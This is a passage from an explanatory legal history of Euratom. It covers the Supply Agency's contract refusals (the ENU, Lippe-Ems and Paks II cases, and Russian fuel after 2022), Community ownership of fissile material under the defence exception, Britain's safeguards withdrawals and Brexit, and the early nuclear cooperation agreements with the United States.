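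In October 1987 ENU asked the Agency to exercise its right of option on 350 tonnes of concentrate. The treaty gives the Agency this option so it can obtain European uranium for users who need it, but no user had ordered these 350 tonnes. ENU asked again a year later, and the Agency replied that the problem was serious and deserved attention.

In December 1989 the European energy commissioner, Cardoso e Cunha, wrote that the Agency's supply policy should include a "special course of action" for cases like ENU's. According to the Advocate General's opinion on the legal site lagen.nu, ENU took this to mean that the Agency should buy its stock of uranium. The Agency had little money of its own, so it would have needed a utility to pay. It asked utilities to take some, but none agreed because ENU's price was too high.

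ENU formally complained to the Commission in December 1990. It wanted the Commission to

- order the Agency to apply the treaty's supply chapter as written
- investigate how utilities could import uranium freely while Portuguese uranium went unsold
- threaten action against utilities that went on importing
- discuss compensation
- make the Agency carry out the special course of action.

The Commission acknowledged the letter but did not rule on it, although the treaty gave it one month to decide. ENU sued, and in February 1993 the Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The judges treated the Agency's years of delay as an implied refusal to exercise its option, and held that the Commission had broken the treaty by not ruling on that refusal. The judgment entitled ENU to a decision from the Commission but did not guarantee it a sale.

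Five months later, the European Commission rejected every request in its *Commission Decision of 19 July 1993* (1993). It said that utilities could negotiate with producers inside or outside the Community, and that neither the treaty nor the Agency's Rules gave European producers any preference. The special course of action could therefore mean only serious and sustained efforts to persuade utilities to buy, which the Agency had been making since 1987.

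ENU's best legal argument relied on Article 66, which lets users buy abroad on their own if the Agency cannot supply them at a reasonable price. ENU reasoned that if users need a special exception to buy abroad, imports must be unlawful while European uranium is available. The Commission answered that Article 66 covers only crises, when users may deal with foreign suppliers without the Agency. In normal times they can import as long as the Agency signs the contract.

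ENU lost at the Court of First Instance, the lower of the Community's two courts, on 15 September 1995 (Euratom Supply Agency, *Legal basis*). The Court of Justice dismissed its appeal on 11 March 1997. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 59* (1997), the judges held that Article 66 did not prohibit imports in every case where European uranium was available at a price that was not excessive. They also upheld the finding that Cardoso e Cunha's letter indicated an intention, not a commitment. ENU got no damages because the Commission had done nothing unlawful after the 1993 judgment.

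The Community's ownership was not at issue in the case because it does not cover natural uranium. ENU relied on the Agency's contracting monopoly and its option, and the courts confirmed that the Agency may use these powers but need not use them to help a particular seller. The lower court gave the Agency broad discretion in economic, commercial and nuclear policy, and said judges should look only for a "manifestly wrong assessment or misuse of power".

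France had wanted a preference for European producers in 1971 and again in 1979. ENU's defeat confirmed that the treaty contained no such preference. Losing the French state power company as a customer had hurt ENU most.

Ordinary trade law would hardly have helped ENU either. Duties on unfairly cheap imports could have raised prices for every utility in Europe, but they would not have required anyone to buy Portuguese uranium. A Portuguese subsidy would have been the more direct remedy, and it would have needed the Commission's approval under state aid rules. Portugal stopped mining uranium in 2001.

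### Four hundred tonnes of cheap uranium

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its successor states had large stocks of uranium and needed foreign currency, so they sold at prices that many Western mines could not match. The German company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), which ran a nuclear power station, took advantage of these prices in November 1993. It agreed to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium, already converted for enrichment, from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), then state-owned.

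KLE's contract reached the Agency on 29 November. It did not state the uranium's origin, and the price was low, so on 10 December the Agency asked where the uranium would come from. BNFL replied on 14 December that it would come from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, probably from Russia.

On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract but added a condition that none of the uranium could originate, directly or indirectly, in a CIS country. This was in effect a refusal, since BNFL had planned to get the uranium from the CIS. KLE could still enforce the contract if BNFL could deliver uranium from elsewhere.

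KLE complained to the Commission that the Agency had missed its deadline of ten working days and had no power to impose the condition. The Commission rejected the first complaint on 4 February and the second on 21 February. In the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994), it answered KLE's arguments at length, including these:

| KLE's argument | The Commission's answer |
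|---|---|
| The Agency must sign any contract that meets the formal requirements. | The Agency's Rules allow it to refuse, and letting companies negotiate did not remove that power. |
| Limiting imports is trade policy, which belongs under the European Community's general treaty. | The Euratom Treaty has its own rules on nuclear supply, and these take precedence. |
| KLE was buying from another European company, so the Agency should have refused BNFL's purchase from its foreign supplier instead. | It would be unfair to sign KLE's contract while knowing the origin and then block BNFL's source. |
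| Emergency stocks or support for prospecting would have been less harmful to users. | The Commission and the Council are responsible for these, not the Agency. |
| Other utilities were bypassing the Agency. | KLE cannot rely on other companies' illegal conduct. |

KLE also objected that the Agency had never published its limit on CIS uranium. The Commission replied that the general policy was well known, that companies helped to shape it through the Agency's Advisory Committee, and that KLE representatives had attended a meeting where the Agency explained it. It added that the Agency would have to consider what measures to take if the industry preferred formal quotas like those in farm policy, but that users and producers had almost unanimously opposed them.

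### Why the Agency could say no

Under Article 61 the Agency must meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. The Court of First Instance ruled on 25 February 1997 that KLE's contract faced three such obstacles:

1. **Dependence.** The Agency could restrict imports that made the Community's supply less diverse. Unlimited CIS uranium might have displaced the Community's traditional suppliers, with no guarantee that it would remain available.
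2. **Price.** The Community's trade agreement with the Soviet Union required market-related prices. KLE's price was well below the Agency's published average for long-term contracts, and even below the average spot price.
3. **Equal access.** KLE would have had a larger share of the cheap uranium than other users were allowed.

The court agreed that the ten-day time limit could not start until the Agency knew the uranium's origin, because the Agency could not otherwise judge whether the supply was reliable. The Court of Justice rejected KLE's appeal in April 1999.

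The Agency limited supplies from the CIS to 25 per cent of each utility's needs. A large reactor that uses roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year could get about 50 tonnes from the CIS, so 400 tonnes would be eight years' allowance. The Commission described the acceptable share as 20 to 25 per cent and said the lack of a precise figure made it easier to take account of each case. The court accepted this, calling the threshold a flexible internal criterion, not a strict rule. This was convenient for the Agency but made it hard for a utility to know in advance which contracts the Agency would sign.

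The equal access argument is the weakest of the three because it depends on the first. If every utility could buy as much CIS uranium as it liked, a utility that bought a lot of it would have no privilege. Only the Agency's own limit made the cheap uranium scarce. Bouquet writes that the equal access clause was originally meant to let France get uranium from the Belgian Congo once an exclusive contract with the United States ended. KLE also raised this history, but the Commission said it was irrelevant because the treaty has no end date and its provisions remain binding when conditions change.

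The price argument is stronger, though the test relied partly on the Agency's own decisions. Its published averages came from contracts it had already signed. The Commission defined market-related prices as those that reflect production costs and match what producers in market economies charge. Anti-dumping law makes a similar comparison for exports from countries where the state controls prices.

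The dependence argument mattered most. It concerned the reliability of future supply, which the Court of First Instance had described in the ENU case as the Agency's most important objective. It also had political backing from a 1986 Council resolution calling for geographical diversification of the Community's energy sources, which both the Commission and the court cited. In June 1994, a few months after the Agency refused KLE's uranium, the Council and the Commission also endorsed limits on former Soviet supplies in an unpublished joint declaration at Corfu.

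The Commission's positions in the two cases fit together a little awkwardly. In July 1993 it told ENU that European producers had no right to preference over cheaper foreign ones. Seven months later it told KLE that the treaty's duty to develop nuclear energy meant taking producers' interests into account. The two positions can be reconciled, because utilities that limit their dependence on one region can still buy from Canada or Australia. But a European mine that could not compete with Canadian or Australian mines gained nothing from the policy.

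KLE had asked for the original contract or, failing that, compensation for the higher price of replacement uranium and other costs, but it received neither. Unless BNFL could find equally cheap uranium elsewhere, KLE and its customers paid the extra cost of diversifying the Community's uranium supply.

### Could trade law have stopped the same uranium?

The Agency's power in this case came from its contracting monopoly, supported by the Council's energy policy and the trade agreement. The Agency could have imposed the same condition without common ownership, which did not cover the natural uranium KLE was buying.

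The United States restricted the same kind of uranium without a supply agency. In 1992 its Commerce Department suspended anti-dumping investigations, and in return former Soviet republics agreed to limit their exports. According to Bouquet's article for the Nuclear Energy Agency, American supply contracts generally do not need government approval, but trade restrictions can require the Commerce Department to approve particular import contracts. So trade law could achieve much the same result.

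The other European options would have been slower and more visible. An anti-dumping duty requires an investigation and applies to all importers of the product from the country concerned. An ordinary import quota would have needed the support of member governments in the Council. The Agency could act within ten working days and without a vote.

A utility can pay a duty and import as much as it likes, but it cannot pay to get round a refused signature. The Agency can also set a separate limit for each utility. Bouquet reports that the Agency and the Commission divided the permitted former Soviet supplies among users in proportion to their needs, which is close to what Article 60 prescribes for a shortage. This was the nearest the Agency came to the rationing planned in the treaty, although the world had too much uranium in the 1990s and the shortage was caused by policy.

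### Hungary's fuel contract with Russia

In January 2014 Hungary agreed that Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, would build two reactors next to the four Soviet-designed ones at Paks. Russia offered a loan of up to €10 billion for the project, known as Paks II. That December the two sides signed contracts for construction, maintenance support and fuel. The fuel contract made Rosatom the only supplier for 20 years.

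This time the Agency objected to the length of the contract as much as to the supplier's country. In March 2015 the press reported that the Agency had refused to sign and that the Commission supported it. The Hungarian government denied that anyone had blocked the project and said talks were continuing. The following month it announced that the Agency had approved the contract after Hungary and Rosatom agreed to cut the exclusive period from 20 years to ten, after which Hungary could buy fuel from other companies. The contract is secret, so these public statements are the main evidence of what changed.

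Ten years is also the longest a supply contract can run under Article 60 without the Commission's approval. A 20-year contract therefore needed approval from both the Agency and the Commission, and Hungary was unlikely to get the Commission's once it had sided with the Agency. This probably explains the compromise better than any calculation of how much Russian fuel was acceptable.

The Agency's intervention changed Rosatom's long-term position more than Hungary's immediate plans. The reactors were years from needing fuel, and no Western company made fuel for that model in 2015, so Russia would probably have supplied the first loads anyway. But a 20-year exclusive contract would have discouraged anyone from developing an alternative, because the only customer in Hungary could not have bought it until the contract ended.

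The Community owns enriched uranium, including reactor fuel, but this gave the Agency no extra leverage here. The Community would have owned each batch only once it entered the country, long after the parties had settled the terms. The Agency could stop the contract because the contract was not valid without the Agency's signature. The Commission's political support also mattered, since Hungary could appeal only to the Commission before going to court.

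Competition law might have led to the same result, as it restricts long exclusive supply contracts that shut out rivals. But the Commission would have had to investigate the market first, which can take years. The Agency could insist on a change before the contract took effect.

Ordinary EU law has been a bigger problem for the construction contract. The Commission approved Hungary's state aid for Paks II in 2017. In September 2025 the Court of Justice annulled that approval because the Commission had not properly checked whether Hungary could lawfully award the construction to Rosatom without a competition. The Agency had no say over the choice of builder because its powers cover nuclear material, not power stations.

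### Russian fuel since 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia all had Soviet-designed reactors that used or had long relied on Russian fuel assemblies, the finished bundles of fuel rods. Each reactor type needs its own assembly design. A utility can replace Russian uranium with Canadian uranium fairly easily, but a new supplier of assemblies has to design and test them and get the national safety regulator's approval.

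EU governments therefore left nuclear fuel out of their sanctions. They allowed a Russian cargo plane to deliver reactor fuel to Slovakia within days of closing their airspace to Russian aircraft. Sanctions require unanimity, and the Hungarian government repeatedly said it would veto any sanctions on nuclear energy.

The Agency could legally have acted without unanimity in the Council, because it needs no Council vote to refuse a contract. The Lippe-Ems judgments had confirmed that it could refuse one that made the Community too dependent on a single source. But it kept signing contracts while urging utilities to diversify.

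Caution is only part of the explanation. Security of supply was a reason to refuse Russian material for KLE, which could buy uranium from many countries, but a reason to sign for a Slovak reactor with no other approved fuel. The Agency also could not reopen contracts it had signed before the war, and these covered most deliveries.

The Commission proposed a stricter approach in its 6 May 2025 roadmap for ending Russian energy imports. It planned to restrict new contracts that need the Agency's signature and cover Russian uranium, enriched uranium or other nuclear materials, starting on a date to be set. It also announced trade measures against Russian enriched uranium. The Agency can stop new contracts by refusing to sign them, and a duty can make deliveries under existing contracts more expensive.

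The EU legislation that followed did not restrict nuclear fuel. The Commission's proposal of June 2025 covered gas and oil, and the regulation adopted in January 2026 phases out Russian gas imports. The United States had moved faster. In 2024 Congress passed an ordinary law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium, although the government can grant waivers until the end of 2027 to companies that have no alternative.

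In 2025 Russia supplied 16 per cent of the EU's natural uranium and 23 per cent of its enrichment. Both shares were below the ceiling that the Agency applied to KLE, but that ceiling covered the whole CIS. Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan together supplied about 47 per cent of the EU's natural uranium that year, nearly twice the old limit for a single utility. The Agency evidently no longer treats the former Soviet republics as one source. That is reasonable because their politics have diverged so far, though some Kazakh uranium still reaches Europe through Russia.

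The Agency probably could not cut Russian supply to zero on its own authority. The Lippe-Ems judgments rest on diversification, which justifies limiting any one supplier but does not clearly justify banning one. A ban aimed at Russia's conduct would look more like foreign policy, and a utility that wanted a small amount of Russian uranium could argue that the purchase threatened nobody's security of supply. The Agency would have a stronger case if it could show that Russia had become an unreliable supplier. It could also refuse contracts more easily now that every EU operator of Soviet-designed reactors has a contract with a non-Russian fuel supplier, because a refusal is less likely to leave a reactor without fuel.

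## Where does the Community's ownership stop?

A government that wants full control of its enriched uranium or plutonium can end the Community's title by moving the material into its defence programme or by leaving Euratom. Britain has done both, although most of the removals for defence that its ministers disclosed were tiny.

### The defence exception

The Community owns only material under safeguards, so any limit on safeguards also limits its ownership. The most important limit is in Article 84. Safeguards may not cover material intended for defence needs while it is being specially processed for that purpose, or afterwards, once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan.

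Consider ten kilograms of plutonium from a French reactor:

1. A civil plant separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. Inspectors can check it, and the Community owns it.
2. The government decides to use it for warheads. On the wording of Article 84 this changes nothing yet, because a decision is not processing.
3. A weapons plant starts turning the plutonium into warhead parts. Safeguards stop, and the Community's title stops with them.
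4. The finished warhead goes to an air base, where the exception still applies.
5. Years later France dismantles the warhead and puts the plutonium in a civil store. Inspectors can check it again, and the Community should become its owner again.

The Community cannot refuse the third step. The treaty provides for no payment at that point, and the Community loses nothing because it never paid for the plutonium. The treaty also does not name the new owner, but Article 91 leaves ownership to national law, which would presumably give the plutonium to the French state.

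A government can use the exception without breaking a promise. Euratom's inspectors check that users do not divert material from its declared use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, instead looks for diversion from peaceful use to weapons, according to IRSN's *Non-prolifération nucléaire*, a handbook chapter from the French radiation protection institute. So someone who declares a military use and keeps to it has diverted nothing in Euratom's sense.

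Article 84 applies to every member, but most have given up nuclear weapons under a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a statement published by Ireland's parliament, the Irish government said that thirteen of the then fifteen EU members had done so (Oireachtas, 1997). France and Britain were the exceptions, and since Britain left, France has been the only one.

### Two weapons programmes in one Community

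France planned to produce plutonium on a large scale before anyone proposed Euratom. Its first five-year nuclear plan, from July 1952, aimed for 50 kilograms a year, which CVCE estimates was in theory enough for six to eight bombs. The CEA ran both the civil and the military work, and it made the first plutonium for weapons in its reactors at Marcoule. CVCE notes that military and civil uses were extremely difficult to separate, which led some French commanders to oppose any European atomic body with authority over governments. Article 84 in effect let France decide for itself which uses were military.

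In July 1978 France signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, to which Euratom is also a party. It covers only material that France designates, in installations that France chooses. France has been much less open than Britain about the material outside the agreement. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, a review of world stocks, could use official declarations for the United States and Britain but had to estimate production and holdings for France and five other states. There is therefore no official French total for plutonium or enriched uranium that has left safeguards.

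Britain joined Euratom in 1973, 26 years after it formally began its weapons programme. Two of its nuclear power stations, Calder Hall in north-west England and Chapelcross in Scotland, could produce either plutonium for warheads or electricity for the public. The government kept both stations, and the uranium that fuelled them, outside safeguards. Calder Hall came under Euratom safeguards in 1996, but Chapelcross was still making tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, and stayed out.

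Fuel from these stations went through the same reprocessing plant at Sellafield as fuel from civil ones. The operator could not follow individual atoms through the plant, so it credited plutonium to each customer according to the amount of fuel reprocessed that year. The UK government's official history *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000) compares this to financial accounts, where every customer's balance is right although nobody traces particular banknotes. The Community's property at Sellafield was therefore to some extent a balance in a ledger.

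The same history lists yearly deliveries of plutonium from Sellafield to Aldermaston, where Britain makes its warheads. From April 1973 to March 1996 they total about 3.55 tonnes. This is more than Britain put into its own weapons, because it includes some plutonium that Aldermaston had sent back for recovery and received again. It probably also includes most of the 0.8 tonnes that Britain sent to the United States between 1975 and 1979 in exchange for material for its own defence programme. The Americans used some of that plutonium in nuclear weapons. All 0.8 tonnes came from Britain's military reactors, so the Community had never owned the plutonium, although Britain was a member at the time.

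Britain also kept plutonium outside safeguards that it did not want for weapons. There were two cases:

- Aldermaston made experimental fuel for civil reactors. After 1973 the plutonium in this fuel was exempt while it was on the site, because inspectors could have seen military secrets there. In the year to March 1974, Aldermaston sent 256 kilograms of plutonium in such fuel to the civil research centre at Winfrith.
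- Calder Hall and Chapelcross produced plutonium of a lower grade when they were run for electricity or tritium. The Ministry of Defence never needed the stock at Sellafield for warheads, but kept it outside safeguards so that nobody could use the figures to work out how much weapons-grade plutonium the reactors had made.

Neither case fits Article 84 well. The fuel for Winfrith was not intended for defence, and the second stock was a by-product held at Sellafield that nobody was processing for weapons. On a strict reading, the Community should have owned this plutonium. In practice, the exception protected military secrets as well as military material.

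### What Britain took out, and what it put in

Britain's own safeguards agreement with the IAEA and Euratom took effect on 14 August 1978. According to *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from Euratom, it was the first of its kind with a nuclear-weapon state. Article 14 covered withdrawals of material from safeguards for national security reasons. Britain had to notify Euratom and the IAEA in advance, but it treated withdrawal as its right. The Community could therefore know that it was about to lose ownership of material without being able to prevent it.

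For years British ministers disclosed very little. According to Hansard (the official record of Parliament) for 26 July 1985, a minister confirmed that Britain had withdrawn some plutonium for defence purposes under this article. He said it had not come from civil reactors and declined to give details. According to Hansard for 21 May 1990, a minister still refused to publish figures.

In January 1994 the government finally gave a total. Hansard's *Safeguards Agreement* records 571 notifications of withdrawal from safeguards since May 1979. Most concerned material that went to a defence site for processing and came back, or small amounts for research and for shielding radioactive sources. Seventy involved plutonium, according to Hansard for 1 February 1994. The minister said these were either small samples or temporary exchanges with the civil system that caused no net loss of plutonium from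 safeguards. That could explain the 1985 answer, if the plutonium withdrawn then was military material that had temporarily entered the civil system. The public had to rely on the minister's account, though Euratom and the IAEA had the individual notifications.

The total had reached 591 by July 1998, when the government promised to withdraw only small quantities unsuitable for explosives and to publish the figures. It has since reported the following:

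| Period | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium | Depleted uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2002 | Micrograms | About 6 grams | |
| 2018 | | | 516 kg |
| 2020 | None | None | |
| 2025 | Less than 1 milligram | None | 408 kg |

The 2002 figures are in Hansard for 2 December 2002. The others are in annual statements from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, such as *Withdrawals for 2018*, *Withdrawals for 2020* and *Withdrawals for 2025*. Blank cells are amounts left out here. The depleted uranium is mostly shielding in containers, and the Community never owned it because it is a source material. In 2002 and 2020, at least, the withdrawals removed almost nothing that the Community owned.

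Britain nevertheless kept the legal right to withdraw. An MP asked the government to negotiate the deletion of Article 14, and the minister refused (Hansard, *Nuclear Materials Safeguards*, 2000).

Far more material moved in the other direction. In July 1998 the government's Strategic Defence Review made public for the first time how much material Britain held outside safeguards. The IAEA's *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998), a British statement from that September, gives the figures and the plans for the material:

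| Material | Outside safeguards until 1998 | To move into safeguards | To stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 7.6 tonnes | 4.4 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium | 21.9 tonnes | None | 21.9 tonnes |
| Other uranium | 15,000 tonnes | Over 9,000 tonnes | Under 6,000 tonnes |

Britain kept the highly enriched uranium it no longer needed for warheads to use as submarine fuel. Of the 4.4 tonnes of plutonium, 4.1 tonnes was lower-grade, and almost all of that was already at Sellafield. This lower-grade stock came under safeguards in July and August 1998, according to Hansard for 14 March 2000. The other 0.3 tonnes was weapons-grade, and Aldermaston had moved 112 kilograms of it by July 2000.

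Under Article 86, the Community should have become the owner of all this plutonium when it came under safeguards. The British government told the IAEA about the inspections that would follow but did not mention ownership. Some of the plutonium hardly moved, and if its owner changed, it was because of which inspectors had access to it.

### A reactor in Greenwich and a submarine in Gibraltar

Article 84 directly limits only safeguards, and through them ownership. In the early 2000s the Commission argued that Euratom's rules on health and radioactive waste did apply to military sites. The British government disagreed, and an English court sided with it in a case about radioactive discharges. According to Estates Gazette, the court thought Euratom's real concern was a common market in nuclear goods, which had nothing to do with military uses. The judges based this view on the European Court's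 Ruling 1/78.

The Commission sued Britain over Jason, a small reactor that the Ministry of Defence ran at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996. Article 37 of the treaty requires member states to send the Commission data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so it can judge whether the waste could contaminate another member state. Britain had sent no data on the waste from dismantling Jason.

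On 12 April 2005 the Court's Grand Chamber dismissed the case and ordered the Commission to pay Britain's costs, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK for failing to fulfil its health and safety* (2005). France had intervened on Britain's side. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, summarises the Court's two main reasons. The treaty's preamble refers to nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes", and the treaty has no clause protecting members' essential defence interests. The Economic Community's treaty, signed by the same states on the same day, has such clauses. The judges inferred that the drafters had left military activities out of the treaty altogether, since they would otherwise have written in an exception.

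Article 84 looks like such an exception. The two can be reconciled, because Article 84 limits only one chapter, while the Economic Community's clauses protected security interests in general. But if the treaty had never covered military activities, the drafters would hardly have needed Article 84.

The second case concerned HMS Tireless, a British nuclear-powered submarine that stayed in Gibraltar from May 2000 to May 2001 for repairs to a leak in its reactor's cooling circuit. *STJCE de 09.03.2006, Comisión/Reino Unido, C-65/04, Tireless* (Verdú Baeza, 2006) traces the leak to a crack where two pipes joined. The Commission argued that Britain should have told the local population what to do in a radiological emergency, as a Euratom directive required. The Court's Advocate General advised the judges to dismiss the case, although he regretted that people had not been informed (Agence Europe,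 *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine*, 2005). The Court dismissed it on 9 March 2006.

Both cases were about public health, and the judges did not have to decide who owned anything. But in the Jason case the Court ruled broadly that the treaty "is not applicable to uses of nuclear energy for military purposes", as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. If so, the Community has no title to material in military use, even where Article 84 does not clearly exempt it. Britain could then have defended keeping its lower-grade plutonium outside safeguards by arguing that the reactors' whole operation was military. The judgments left open how the Community could tell when a government had labelled something military for convenience.

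### What happened to title when Britain left

Britain notified the EU on 29 March 2017 that it was leaving both the Union and Euratom. The Community then owned most of the civil plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. In a June 2017 position paper, the Commission treated the ownership of this material and of the inspectors' equipment as a matter for the withdrawal agreement.

At the end of 2010 Britain had 114.8 tonnes of civil plutonium in store, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom declares civilian plutonium and HEU holdings in 2010* (2011), and Sellafield went on reprocessing for another decade. Foreign customers owned 28 tonnes of the 2010 stock, though much of that belonged to Japanese utilities and was exempt from the Community's title because they had only sent it for processing.

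Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) ended the Community's ownership of special fissile material in Britain at the end of the transition period, on 31 December 2020. Ownership passed to whoever had the unlimited right of use and consumption on that date, with no need to move material or sign a contract. For most of the plutonium, the new owner was the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a British public body.

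Holders based in the remaining member states posed a harder problem. Suppose a German utility still had a tonne of plutonium at Sellafield. It too became the full owner, but under Article 83(3) the Community kept several powers over the material:

- It can require the utility to deposit the plutonium with the Agency or in a store that the Commission can supervise.
- It can conclude any contract to supply the plutonium to a buyer in Britain or another outside country.
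- It can apply some of Euratom's rules on notifying exports, and Germany must authorise any export to another outside country.
- It can exercise "any other rights" that the treaty derives from ownership.

If the utility brought the plutonium home, the Community would presumably become its owner again, because Article 86 covers imports.

This list is evidence of what title was worth, because the Community in effect gave up title to this plutonium and kept every power it could identify. The first three items come from the treaty's safeguards and supply chapters and from ordinary export controls. Only the fourth comes from ownership, and the negotiators named no right that it covers. They may have added it out of caution.

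Britain also agreed to run safeguards as effective, and with the same coverage, as the Community's. It had to replace the agreements it had shared as a member, which took more work than the transfer of title:

| Arrangement as a member | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Euratom inspections | A national system run by ONR |
| The 1978 agreement and its protocol with the IAEA and Euratom | Two agreements with the IAEA, signed on 7 June 2018 |
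| Euratom's cooperation agreements with supplier countries | Britain's own agreements, including ones with the United States, Australia and Canada in 2018 |
| Free movement of nuclear goods between members | A cooperation agreement with Euratom, concluded at the end of 2020 |

The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards* (2018) gives the dates of the IAEA agreements. The new safeguards agreement again allows exclusions "for national security reasons only" (UK government, 2024). Britain can therefore keep material for defence much as it could when the Community owned its civil stock.

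### Did title give Brussels any bargaining power?

There is no good evidence that the Community's title served as a bargaining chip when Britain left Euratom. It gave the Community little to threaten Britain with, because the material was on British soil, mostly in the hands of British holders with an unlimited right to use it. Without an agreement, Euratom's safeguards in Britain would have ended, and the Community's title with them. The British Parliament could then have settled ownership by passing a law.

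The Brexit withdrawal agreement required Britain to reimburse the Union for the inspectors' equipment, at its value in the 2020 accounts, but it has no payment clause for the nuclear material. Any gain or loss in the material's value falls to its holder, so the Community had no financial stake to sell.

The Community may even have been glad to give up title. Plutonium that nobody plans to use is expensive to guard and store, and without inspectors in the country, the Community could have faced awkward questions about its responsibility for the material. Under Article 80 of the withdrawal agreement, Britain took sole responsibility for handling all the material on its territory in line with international law.

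A sudden break would have caused some trouble for companies, because a bank lending against uranium stored in Britain would not have known who owned it. But the greater risk to Britain was losing the inspections and cooperation agreements that its foreign suppliers required. Without them, its power stations could have struggled to import fuel and parts, whoever owned the material already in the country.

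## What did the Community gain by dealing with the United States as one party?

The Community has negotiated with the United States on behalf of its members since 1958. This helped them most between 1978 and 1996, when they kept receiving American fuel without granting the United States the control over reprocessing that a new American law required. The Community's ownership of the fuel had little to do with this benefit. Britain relied on Euratom's nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia until 2018, when it needed its own.

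### Who may sign an agreement

Chapter 10 of the treaty (Articles 101 to 106) covers agreements with outsiders. Article 101 lets the Community conclude agreements with a foreign state, an international organisation or a foreign company on anything within its powers. The Commission negotiates on the Council's instructions, and the Council must approve the result by a qualified majority, so one government cannot block an agreement. Under Article 102, agreements that the Community signs together with member states take effect only when each state involved has told the Commission that the agreement applies under its national law.

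Member states can still make their own nuclear agreements, but Article 103 requires them to send the draft to the Commission first. The Commission has a month to object to any clause that would impede the treaty. If it objects, the government cannot sign until it has met the objection or the Court of Justice has ruled on the clause. Article 104 prevents companies from using their foreign contracts as an excuse for breaking the treaty.

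Several of the Six already had agreements with the United States when the treaty took effect in 1958. Article 105 kept such agreements valid if the government reported them to the Commission within 30 days. Under Article 106, the government and the Commission then had to negotiate with the foreign partner so that the Community could take over the agreement "as far as possible". The partner could refuse because it was not a party to the treaty.

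Mathijsen thought that these articles made the Community the exclusive channel for its members' foreign relations on civil nuclear energy. He argued that transferring the old agreements would be pointless if governments could make new ones. That goes further than the text, because Article 103 has governments send the Commission their draft agreements, which implies that they can still make them. His view was more accurate for fuel, since Article 73 requires the Commission's prior consent to any agreement that includes deliveries within the Agency's powers.

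### Reactors on American credit

The first agreement between the United States and the Community took effect on 27 August 1958, less than eight months after the treaty did. A second, signed that November, contained the detailed terms. The two sides planned large power stations in the Community with a total capacity of about a million kilowatts. The stations were to use reactor types already well developed in the United States and were meant to come close to competing with coal and oil on cost.

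In August 1958 Congress passed the Euratom Cooperation Act, which let the US Atomic Energy Commission support the programme in three main ways:

- It could sell or lease the Community up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, half as much again as Eisenhower had offered to all foreign countries in February 1956.
- It could guarantee the performance of the fuel, at a cost of up to $90 million.
- It could buy up to 4,100 kilograms of the plutonium that the reactors produced, for peaceful use only.

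The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, added a loan of up to $135 million for construction. The two sides also set up a joint research programme, which received more than 400 proposals.

The power stations opened late and had less capacity than planned. Mathijsen wrote in 1961 that only one of the expected five reactors would be running by the end of 1963, and that two more might follow by the end of 1965. He attributed the shortfall to the end of the conventional fuel shortage that the programme had assumed, and to some conditions that utilities found unattractive. All three reactors opened later than he forecast. Garigliano in Italy began supplying electricity in 1964, and Gundremmingen in West Germany and Chooz in France followed around the end of 1966 and in 1967. Together they had about two-thirds of the planned capacity.

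Dealing with the United States as one party got Europeans a more generous offer than they could use. On paper, the American government kept Dulles's 1956 promise of greater resources for a real community. But utilities decided whether to build nuclear plants, and cheap oil mattered more to them than fuel guarantees.

### Who held title to American fuel?

Enriched uranium the United States sold to the Community became Community property in the usual way. Congress wanted security for anything sold on credit, so the Act required the equivalent of a first lien, which is a claim on the material that ranks ahead of other creditors' claims if the buyer does not pay.

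Leasing was harder to fit into the treaty. In 1961 it cost Europeans less than buying, but under a lease the lessor has to remain the owner. If Article 86 made the Community the sole owner of all enriched uranium that entered it, the US government would lose title to leased fuel on delivery. According to Mathijsen, people at first thought the article ruled out leasing for this reason.

He argued that the drafters could not have intended such an expensive result. In his view the Community's ownership was essentially administrative, and someone else could own the same material at the same time. This reading was convenient, but he based it more on the consequences than on the wording of Article 86. It also slightly weakened the common ownership the Americans had wanted in 1956, so that Europeans could use their cheapest way of getting American fuel.

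### Letting Europe inspect itself

American agreements with individual countries normally gave the United States the right to send its own inspectors. In the 1958 agreement it accepted inspection by Euratom alone, and Britain and Canada did the same in 1959. Mathijsen called this an exception to their usual policy.

Critics objected that this system let Europe inspect itself, and the Soviet Union later made the same complaint during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The objection had some force because the Community wanted a large nuclear industry and its inspectors worked for the institution promoting one. The inspectors checked whether users kept to their declared purpose, which the Euratom Treaty allowed to be military. The United States had also accepted the system before it existed. Euratom's controls took effect in June 1959, and its first inspections took place at the beginning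 of 1960.

Supporters could reply that the inspectors worked for the Commission, not for the government whose plants they visited. In 1958, a French official was unlikely to hide German plutonium from the Americans. Euratom's inspection was also compulsory and covered all civil material in the Community, whereas the IAEA could inspect only what countries had received through it or voluntarily submitted. The Commission could penalise a company directly, and its most severe penalty was to withdraw the company's material.

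In the agreement, the Community promised that American material would go to peaceful purposes, and the Euratom Treaty required Euratom's inspectors to check that users respected promises made to foreign suppliers. The two sides also agreed to consult regularly and exchange visits so the Americans could judge whether the system worked.

The United States probably let Euratom do its own inspections mainly for political reasons. Eisenhower and Dulles wanted Euratom to succeed, and American inspectors in every European plant would have made the new Commission look unnecessary. The United States also remained practically the only seller of enriched uranium, so it could stop deliveries if it lost confidence in Euratom's inspectors.

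### What Congress asked for in 1978

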